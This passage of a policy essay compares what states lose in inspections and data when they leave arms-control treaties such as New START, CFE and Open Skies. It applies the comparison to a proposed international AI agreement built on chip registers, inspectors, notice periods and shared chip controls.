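How quickly the other parties retaliate depends partly on how many of them there are. Under New START, the United States could withhold its data a month after Russia did, without needing anyone else's agreement. NATO members had to agree on a common policy on the CFE Treaty and took almost four years to stop sharing treaty data with Russia. SWP's *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a paper from a German research institute, described it as likely that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Armenia were secretly passing CFE information to Moscow even after that.

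After the United States left Open Skies, Russia in turn suspected that the American allies still in the treaty would pass their flight data to Washington, as SWP had predicted. That suspicion contributed to the allies' loss of their own flights over Russia. An ally's data can make up for some of what a departing state loses, but the ally may lose its own access as a result.

States also differ in how much they want to hide. The United States sometimes wanted Russian inspectors to look. In 2019 the Pentagon was fitting a few of its submarine missiles with less powerful warheads so that it could answer a limited nuclear attack in Europe with a limited strike. Manzo's study for CNA explains that these missiles would probably carry only one or two warheads each, and that the threat would be more believable if Russian inspectors could confirm this. Shutting out the inspectors would have been a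 small extra loss for Washington, but it was a benefit for the Russian generals who had complained about NATO's visits.

A state should therefore expect to lose a lot by leaving a treaty if its rival is secretive, satellites can't collect the information the treaty provides, the other parties will retaliate at once, and the state itself has little to hide. The United States stayed in New START, but it would have met all four conditions if it had left while inspections were running.

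### What the officials' warnings are worth

Officials have warned much more strongly about losing inspections than about losing pictures from overflights. The contrast is clearest among the heads of US Strategic Command, who all needed to know about the same Russian forces. Chilton expected to lose insight rapidly without New START. Hyten said nothing could replace a hands-on look, and in the Washington Examiner's *America’s nuclear commander defends deterrence* he calls the insight from verification "unbelievably important". Admiral Charles Richard, about to take over from Hyten in 2019, was more measured, telling the Senate, according to Vaddi, that the intelligence agencies would probably have to change their priorities and investments to make up for the loss. Haney's public warning about Open Skies concerned what Russia saw on its flights over the United States, and he did not predict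 that his own command would lose sight of Russia.

Politics explains some of this, but probably not all of it. Chilton was helping to get a treaty through the Senate. Hyten had less reason to praise New START, because he served under Donald Trump, who had called it "just another bad deal", according to The Hill's *General warns about weapons not covered by nuclear arms pact with Russia*. Hyten's support was not unconditional, since Defense News (2019) reported that in the same hearing he seemed to leave open the possibility of ending the treaty.

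However, the low estimate of Open Skies' value predates the dispute over leaving the treaty. Amy Woolf, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) that government officials expressed the same view at the Senate's hearings in 1992. Those officials had reason to claim a higher value, because the administration wanted the Senate to approve the treaty.

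The inspections and the pictures also mostly concerned different things. New START inspectors counted nuclear warheads, while Open Skies crews often photographed tanks and airfields, and officials may simply care more about warheads. The CFE Treaty offers a partial check on this explanation, because its inspectors looked at tanks on the ground, and the State Department found that losing those visits was militarily insignificant for NATO as a whole. The strength of a warning therefore seems to depend on what the access revealed as well as how it revealed it.

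None of this measures the loss. The formal estimates are secret, and the CNA study concluded that an unclassified paper could not fully assess how well satellites would fill the gap or what other work would suffer.

The military harm to the United States has at least a rough limit. *Cheaters Beware*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Chilton and Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, thought Russia would gain no significant military advantage by cheating on New START. The Pentagon later took the same view of any plausible expansion of Russia's nuclear forces. A country in that position can lose a lot of information without becoming easy to attack, though it may still spend a lot of money out of caution.

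### Is lost access the main cost?

The best public figures on the price of losing a treaty are for weapons. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimates what the Pentagon would spend if New START lapsed and the United States built back up to the limits in older treaties. START I allowed 6,000 warheads, and START II, which never took effect, would have allowed 3,000 to 3,500.

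The table compares those estimates with the prices of things that might replace lost access or protect against the effects of losing it. The aircraft figure combines Brookes's estimate with the U.S. Air Force's *Arms Control Implementation* (2019), a budget document that lists about $190 million in planned spending on replacement aircraft up to 2022. The other figures come from the Congressional Budget Office and are in 2020 dollars.

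| What the United States might buy | One-time cost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| New Open Skies aircraft | $0.19–0.25 billion | No comparable figure |
| One missile-warning satellite | About $1.1 billion | No figure |
| 40 more missile-defence silos, with interceptors | About $5 billion | No figure |
| A replacement for all the lost intelligence | No figure | No figure |
| START II levels, by loading more warheads on planned missiles | $0.1 billion | None |
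| START II levels, by buying more missiles, submarines and bombers | $114–172 billion | $3–8 billion |
| START I levels, by loading more warheads and buying some new missiles, submarines and bombers | $88–149 billion | $4–10 billion |
| START I levels, mostly by buying more missiles, submarines and bombers | $410–439 billion | $24–28 billion |

These figures are estimated costs of options, not a forecast. The Congressional Budget Office notes that the United States could keep its current plans and spend nothing extra. If it did expand its forces, the cost would probably be higher than estimated, because the estimates leave out any new warheads and bases.

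Most of the large cost figures reflect the loss of limits on weapons rather than the loss of access. If Russia openly doubled its arsenal, the United States might decide to match it even with inspectors at every Russian base. Lost access raises spending only when a government buys weapons because it can't tell what the other side has. The Congressional Budget Office names this as one possible reason for an American build-up but does not say how likely it is.

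Missing information could be expensive even if it only slightly raised the chance that the United States would choose the $114–172 billion expansion. If it raised that chance by 2 percentage points, the expected cost would be about $2.3–3.4 billion, roughly the price of two or three warning satellites. At 10 points, it would be $11–17 billion. Both percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have published a real estimate.

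The cost of replacing the intelligence itself is just as uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office said it could be sizable but gave no total because it didn't know what the government would do. Five missile-warning satellites at $1.1 billion each would cost $5.5 billion, a little over 2 percent of the $240 billion that the Pentagon was already planning to spend on building its next generation of missiles, submarines and bombers. But these satellites detect launches and don't photograph bases, so their price is only a guide.

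No public figures seem to exist for the other work satellites could do if they weren't monitoring Russia, for smaller allies' spending on commercial images, or for Russia's own losses.

Loading more warheads onto missiles that the United States already plans to have is the cheapest way to expand its arsenal and one of the hardest to monitor. It would cost the Pentagon about $100 million, less than a tenth of the price of one warning satellite, and would be much faster than building new missiles. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball asks the five main nuclear powers to promise not to add warheads this way while they negotiate. The promise would be useful, but without inspectors each government would have to trust the others' claims that their missiles carry few warheads.

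Losing access is unlikely to be the main material harm from leaving a treaty that also limits weapons. Losing the limits mattered more when the United States left the INF Treaty, and probably also when it left the Iran deal.

Open Skies is different because it limited no weapons. It provided little besides access, so access was the main thing to lose, even if American officials thought it was worth little to them. New START was similar between 2023 and 2026, when verification had stopped but both governments still promised to keep to the treaty's limits.

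### If the leaver chose to go

One could object that a state that leaves a treaty can't have considered the loss large, because it knew what access it had, compared that with the freedom it would gain, and preferred the freedom.

Some evidence supports this argument. Russia never reopened its bases to inspectors to regain data from NATO or the United States, and the Biden administration declined to rejoin Open Skies. But a government's choice shows only which of two things it valued more. If Belmark values its view of Arden at 10 and its freedom from the treaty at 12, it will leave, but it will still lose something worth 10.

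The government may also have judged badly. There is little evidence of this, because governments seldom publish their reasoning, but the delay between leaving a treaty and losing access would make it an easy mistake. Inspectors in Iran kept all their access for almost three years after the United States left the nuclear deal, so anyone who judged the decision on its early results would have been too optimistic.

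Delay also often leaves the consequences to somebody else. Defense News reported that Hyten told senators in 2019 that he could defend the country and that his successor probably could too, but added, "I worry about the commander after the commander after the commander." He was talking about new Russian weapons outside New START, but knowledge of an arsenal goes out of date on a similar timescale. The Congressional Budget Office did not expect additional missiles, submarines or bombers to be available before the late 2030s or early 2040s, by which time a president who leaves a treaty will be long out of office.

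A president who leaves a treaty can also make it harder for the next president to rejoin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Retiring its Two OC-135 Open Skies Aircraft*, the Air Force began disposing of its Open Skies aircraft before it was clear whether the Biden administration would rejoin the treaty.

The objection also assumes that a government weighs gains and losses as a single actor. Early in 2020, about three months before the United States gave notice of withdrawal, the head of the Pentagon agency in charge of the flights told Congress that his crews were getting more out of the treaty. They had started flying over parts of Russia they had never visited, and had just flown their first January mission, Code and Dagger reported. He was trying to raise the flights' strategic value while the White House was preparing to end them.

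Congress had tried to make the administration properly weigh the consequences of leaving. According to SWP, a law passed in December 2019 required the president to consult allies and explain how staying in the treaty would harm national security. It also called for 120 days' warning before any formal notice. The Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused the administration of breaking these conditions. If he was right, the decision is weaker evidence that anyone had assessed the value of the flights.

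Allies had even less say, since the United States could decide without considering how much they valued the flights. It had planned 21 flights over Russia for 2020, the most the treaty allowed, and dropped the plan on the day it gave notice of withdrawal. Partners who had expected to share those flights lost their places. That day, Germany, France and nine other European states issued a statement in favour of keeping the treaty. All the parties in the German parliament also backed a letter asking Congress to keep the United States in it.

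The argument from choice works better for Russia and the CFE Treaty. General Baluyevsky, who reportedly initiated the exit, wanted the foreign inspectors gone. He also ran the general staff, whose officers would lose NATO's data. Belarus, Russia's closest ally in the treaty, kept its own access for another 16 years.

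## What a state would lose by leaving an AI agreement

No agreement yet gives states the right to inspect one another's AI data centres or question one another's researchers, but researchers have drafted rules in enough detail to work out what a state would lose by leaving. Governments have made much less progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, both favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

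### Chips, sensors and interviews

A company trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips. Using the finished model takes the same kind of chips. Most proposals therefore start with the chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), about a third of what training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took.

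Much of the access would resemble that in arms inspections. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) in declared buildings. It would also submit a register of the chips' types, numbers, locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve medium-sized training runs in person. If a member suspected a hidden site, inspectors could ask to enter it within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who had worked on banned topics.

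Other proposals focus on how to tell what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The rest rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a low-tech option, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

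| Source of information | What it could show | Usable now? | After a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and transfer notices | Where the declared chips are | Yes | Ends |
| Visiting inspectors and cameras | Whether the declared chips are still there | Yes | Ends |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has been running | Not securely | Ends |
| Taps on cables between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Not securely | Ends |
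| Power meters and other sensors | How much computing went on in total | Not securely | Ends |
| Staff interviews | Banned research and hidden projects | Yes | Ends |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Yes | Continues, with less protection |
| Spying and satellites | Large data centres and some secrets | Yes | Continues, against a rival free to hide more |

Inspectors could use the power meters to check a state's account of its computing. Suppose Belmark declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which can do 300,000 chip-days of work in a 30-day month. Belmark lists the jobs they ran, inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust, and the meters show whether the listed jobs account for all the power used. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a training run at the treaty's limit takes about 11,700 chip-days. Belmark could therefore break the limit by hiding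 4 percent of one month's work, so inspectors would need to be able to detect a gap that small.

Even perfect records would not show whether an AI model will do harm, and nobody has a test for this comparable to those used in nuclear verification. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, which trained experts can check against an objective standard. Inspectors could be more confident about how much computing went into an AI model than about what the model can do.

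### What the leaver could still see

Leaving would end most of this access, since registers, inspectors and sensors all depend on the host state's permission. The departing state would still have its satellites, its spies and whatever the other side publishes.

Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. They think intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search becomes quite difficult below 100. A

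 training run at the treaty's limit would take about 12 days on 1,000 chips, or about four months on 100 chips, which would cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices.

A large data centre is easy to photograph, but photographs do not show what is running inside. Its heat output and power use give clues to how hard the chips are working, but they are poor evidence of whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues count satellite images and public information only as supplements to their six layers of verification.

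Searching for one big building may also be the wrong approach, because Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of spreading a training run across many smaller data centres. This is one reason they would rather track chips from the factory onwards. A state that left the agreement would lose the shared record of where those chips had gone. It could still buy market data and spy on chip factories, but it would have no right to check the chips' serial numbers.

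A withdrawal would hurt the remaining members too. Under the draft treaty, a council consisting at first of only the United States and China would oversee and fund the inspectorate. If the United States left before the council had admitted anyone else, China would govern the inspectorate alone, and other members would have to decide whether to trust it. They would also have less information of their own to rely on, because the inspectorate would share everything it learned with Washington and Beijing but could share much less with other members.

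### The leader and the follower

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States left an agreement, it would mainly lose information about whether China was catching up. Testing Chinese models would be a fair substitute as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them for anyone to download. But a published model shows roughly what its developer could do some months earlier, and China could stop the releases at any time.

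China would lose sight of the most advanced work, including models that American companies had not released. Public models can be a poor guide to that work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally in 2026. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's version of a broad capability index, or about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, while two earlier models scored 54.8 and 50.3 percent. Someone who knew only the index score would have missed most of the difference in research ability, the skill that matters most for building the next model.

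Inspections could also help the state that is behind catch up. A Chinese inspector who saw an American company's training code might learn techniques far more valuable than proof of compliance. The draft treaty would forbid inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they had read.

On access alone, the leader has more reason to leave than the follower because it has more secrets to protect and less to learn. Otherwise, the conditions that made leaving damaging in the arms-control cases would largely apply, since each side would be watching a secretive rival whose work satellites cannot see. The positions could reverse if a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough. China would then have the secret to protect, and the United States would badly want the inspectors to stay.

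### Why the information ages faster

At the rate Russia planned to build missiles when START I lapsed, inspectors kept out for four months would have missed about ten new ones. The rest of its force of hundreds would have stayed much the same, but AI models change much more than that in four months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a state that lost access for four months would miss about 5 points of its rival's progress. A seven-month lag between the two states equals about 8 points, so missing one or two quarterly reports could leave the state's picture of its rival out of date by more than half the gap between them.

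If both sides progressed at their ordinary pace, the gap would stay the same, so the danger comes from a follower that speeds up unnoticed. In this table, the leader starts 8.2 points ahead and gains 4.7 points in the four months.

| Follower's pace during the gap | Follower's gain | Leader's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| The usual 14 points a year | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| One and a half times the usual | 7.0 | 5.8 |
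| Twice the usual | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Three times the usual | 14.0 | None; it is 1.2 points behind |

Such speeds are plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. A follower with fewer chips might not match this pace, but it would need to do so only briefly.

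The calculation has serious limits. The 14 points describe progress without an agreement, and a treaty that capped training and banned some research should slow progress a great deal. The figure therefore better fits the months after an exit, or an agreement that only required openness. The index also combines many skills into one number, which can hide a large advance in one of them, as it did with Anthropic's internal model. Inspectors also could not read a rival's score directly, as they could a serial number.

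Knowledge of where a rival might hide a project would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A secret project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 in a year and 1,100 in two years. Intelligence agencies can probably find a project of the original size, but they may miss one that small. The treaty would ban research into more efficient training partly for this reason, but a state outside it could continue that research.

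### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based its estimate on unusually close access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records on test results, computing, staff numbers and use of AI, and held about 15 interviews with employees.

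They learned things the public had not. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. There, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

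The numbers are close, but they bore on an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. A reader of the public report alone would have had much less reason to think so. Anthropic's February report also relied on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

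On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, METR measured progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. After weeks of access with a cooperative host, the inspectors still had an estimate that could be off by half, and they would learn less from a hostile one.

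METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether the findings depended on it, so readers could see how much they were taking on trust.

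Any member of the Open Skies Treaty could show a parliament the pictures taken under it. METR's best evidence is much harder to share. It is useful because it reveals how a leading company works, and the company will not let competitors see it for the same reason. This is a commercial version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections. The draft treaty would make the problem worse because its inspectorate would withhold nothing from the United States or China, and a company that would not publish such evidence would be unlikely to want Chinese officials to have it.

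METR is an imperfect model for a treaty inspector in other ways. Anthropic invited it in without being legally required to, and METR was not looking for a project that the company was trying to hide. The example is better evidence of what a laboratory can reveal voluntarily than of what inspectors could compel it to reveal.

### The state with the most to hide

Suppose Belmark's researchers secretly discover a way to train models three times as fast. Each inspection now risks exposing the discovery, while news of Arden's slower progress is of little use to Belmark. If Belmark left the agreement, it would lose some information it no longer needs and protect its secret. The threat of losing access therefore does least to deter a state with a secret lead, which is the state the others most need to keep in the agreement.

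Better access would not easily solve this problem. More thorough inspections would give an honest member more to lose by leaving, but they would also give Belmark more reason to leave. General Baluyevsky's complaints about NATO inspectors show a milder form of the same problem.

Inspections could still help before Belmark left. They might catch the work early, when it involved only a few dozen people and a suspicious job in the records. If Belmark had always admitted inspectors, a sudden refusal would also alert Arden. But the refusal would be hard to interpret, because ordinary companies have trade secrets too. Anthropic had a commercial reason for removing evidence from METR's report, and a government could give the same reason for closing a laboratory to inspectors, whether or not it was hiding something dangerous.

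### Reputation and the four-month notice period

Finke considers an agreement among NATO members and China to cap the computing used to train AI, assuming that they have no shared means of switching off one another's chips. He argues that the great powers would then lose little materially by breaking the agreement, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Damage to their reputations would matter most if they still gained a lot from trade with other countries, which he thinks is uncertain once some states have advanced AI.

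The history of the six arms-control and nuclear agreements supports his view on access. It includes no clear case of a government reversing its exit to regain the information it had lost, although a state that stayed in a treaty to keep its access would not appear among the exits.

The same cases give less support to the idea that concern for reputation keeps states in treaties. The United States left Open Skies despite European support for the treaty, and Russia's standing in Europe did not stop it from suspending the CFE Treaty. Reputation seems to have had more effect on how states behaved around an exit, as when NATO members took the "high road" and kept sending Russia their CFE data.

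Finke's argument also leaves out the other side's response, which may do more material harm than either. If the United States left an AI agreement, China would have every reason to start training larger models as well. Russia likewise made its restraint after New START depend on American restraint. Finke assumes that members would consider AI about as dangerous as people considered nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that believed this would have a strong reason not to set off a race, regardless of the effect on its reputation. That restraint would fail if the government thought it could win the race safely or feared that the other side was already cheating.

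That fear is one reason Finke would allow members to leave. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips to match the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need time to withdraw and stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but developers have finished one large facility in about four. He therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outside state could catch up, he would drop the right to withdraw.

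Finke's four-month notice period falls between the three months in New START and the six in START I. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require 12 months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years. Finke chose four months to accommodate a state that needs to leave quickly. The remaining states would prefer a longer period, because they would have only those four months to check the departing state's chips and prepare for what it might do next.

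The length of a notice period may matter less than whether states observe it. Russia suspended New START instead of withdrawing, so the treaty's three-month notice period never applied. An AI agreement with a careful withdrawal clause but no rule on suspension would encourage members to do the same. The agreement would need to state what the other members may do when one stops admitting inspectors without formally leaving.

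Finke also recommends that the agreement end after five years. By then, a new organisation would have proposed conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If they were slow to decide, inspections could lapse, as they did when START I expired. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting inspections and chip registers continue for a fixed period after the limits expire.

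### Designing for an exit

Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, inspectors would stay in place while a state withdraws. For 12 months, the withdrawing state would have to cooperate and, under supervision, hand over or disable all its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it complied, it would be unable to train dangerous models by the end of that period, so the other states would lose little when inspections ended.

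A state that leaves to build more powerful AI is unlikely to hand over its chips first. To deter it, the draft treaty relies on the threat of "protective actions", which range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes on data centres. That threat might deter a small country, but a strike on American or Chinese data centres would risk a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed its nuclear tests.

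A more modest version would be easier to get. The leaver would keep its chips but admit inspectors until its last day as a member, and they would finish with a full inventory. A final count of chips would stay useful for longer than a final look at the models, because chips typically remain in service for a few years. It would not reveal chips the leaver had already hidden or bought later. The other members also should not assume from a quiet notice period that access will last, since inspectors can lose it much later, as they did in Iran.

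The members would also have to decide what information a departing state may still receive from those who stay. An AI agreement would produce files as easy to copy as the Open Skies pictures that Russia feared would reach Washington. The draft treaty's withdrawal clause contains no rule for cutting off a departing state's access to inspection data, so for a full year after announcing its withdrawal, a state could apparently keep receiving everything that inspectors learned about its rivals.

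The simplest fix would be to stop sharing that information on the day a state gives notice. But the state would then have a reason to suspend its own cooperation the same day. Collecting less information of value may work better. Inspectors could examine code inside the data centre and report only whether it broke a rule. Baker and colleagues stress technology that would let one side check a rival's declared work without reading it, though much of this technology is not yet secure against a determined government. If each side learns less about the other's methods, a state that leaves can take less with it and gains less by expelling the inspectors.

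An international inspectorate could protect the remaining members if one state left. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, whose inspectors kept working in Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal. Such an agency would need its own staff and a budget that did not depend on one or two governments. The draft treaty's inspectorate would be less independent. Its inspections of suspected sites would require the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Even an independent agency could not inspect a site if the state refused it entry, as the IAEA has found in Iran since 2025.

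Shared control of the chips would do more than any of these to change what a state loses by leaving. Scher and colleagues describe three versions but include none of them in their main withdrawal terms. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's large groups of chips. New chips could need a licence that stops working unless several countries keep renewing it. Or members could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left. A state that left would then lose the use of its own machines, even if it did not care about inspecting anyone else's.

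Losses under Belfield's proposed chip agreement would come more slowly. States that did not meet the agency's standards could not import advanced chips, and they would struggle to find another supplier because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies. A country that had to import its chips would suffer as its old ones wore out. The United States would be less exposed because it is home to Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. Its main concern would be access to the Taiwanese factories that make them.

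A switch strong enough to restrain a great power would also be dangerous, because in a crisis Arden could shut down the chips that Belmark's banks and hospitals rely on, or threaten to. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. If Belmark is one of them, it can block the use of the switch when Arden needs it most. Otherwise, Belmark has to trust states that may side with Arden. Few governments would accept either arrangement unless they feared an AI race more than they feared each other.

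Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand tampering by governments afraid of being caught, although adding some controls to existing chips might take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. A government that was openly leaving would no longer worry about being caught, and could assign its best engineers to removing the controls. China's own chip industry is also growing, so a licence built into chips from Taiwan would constrain it less each year.
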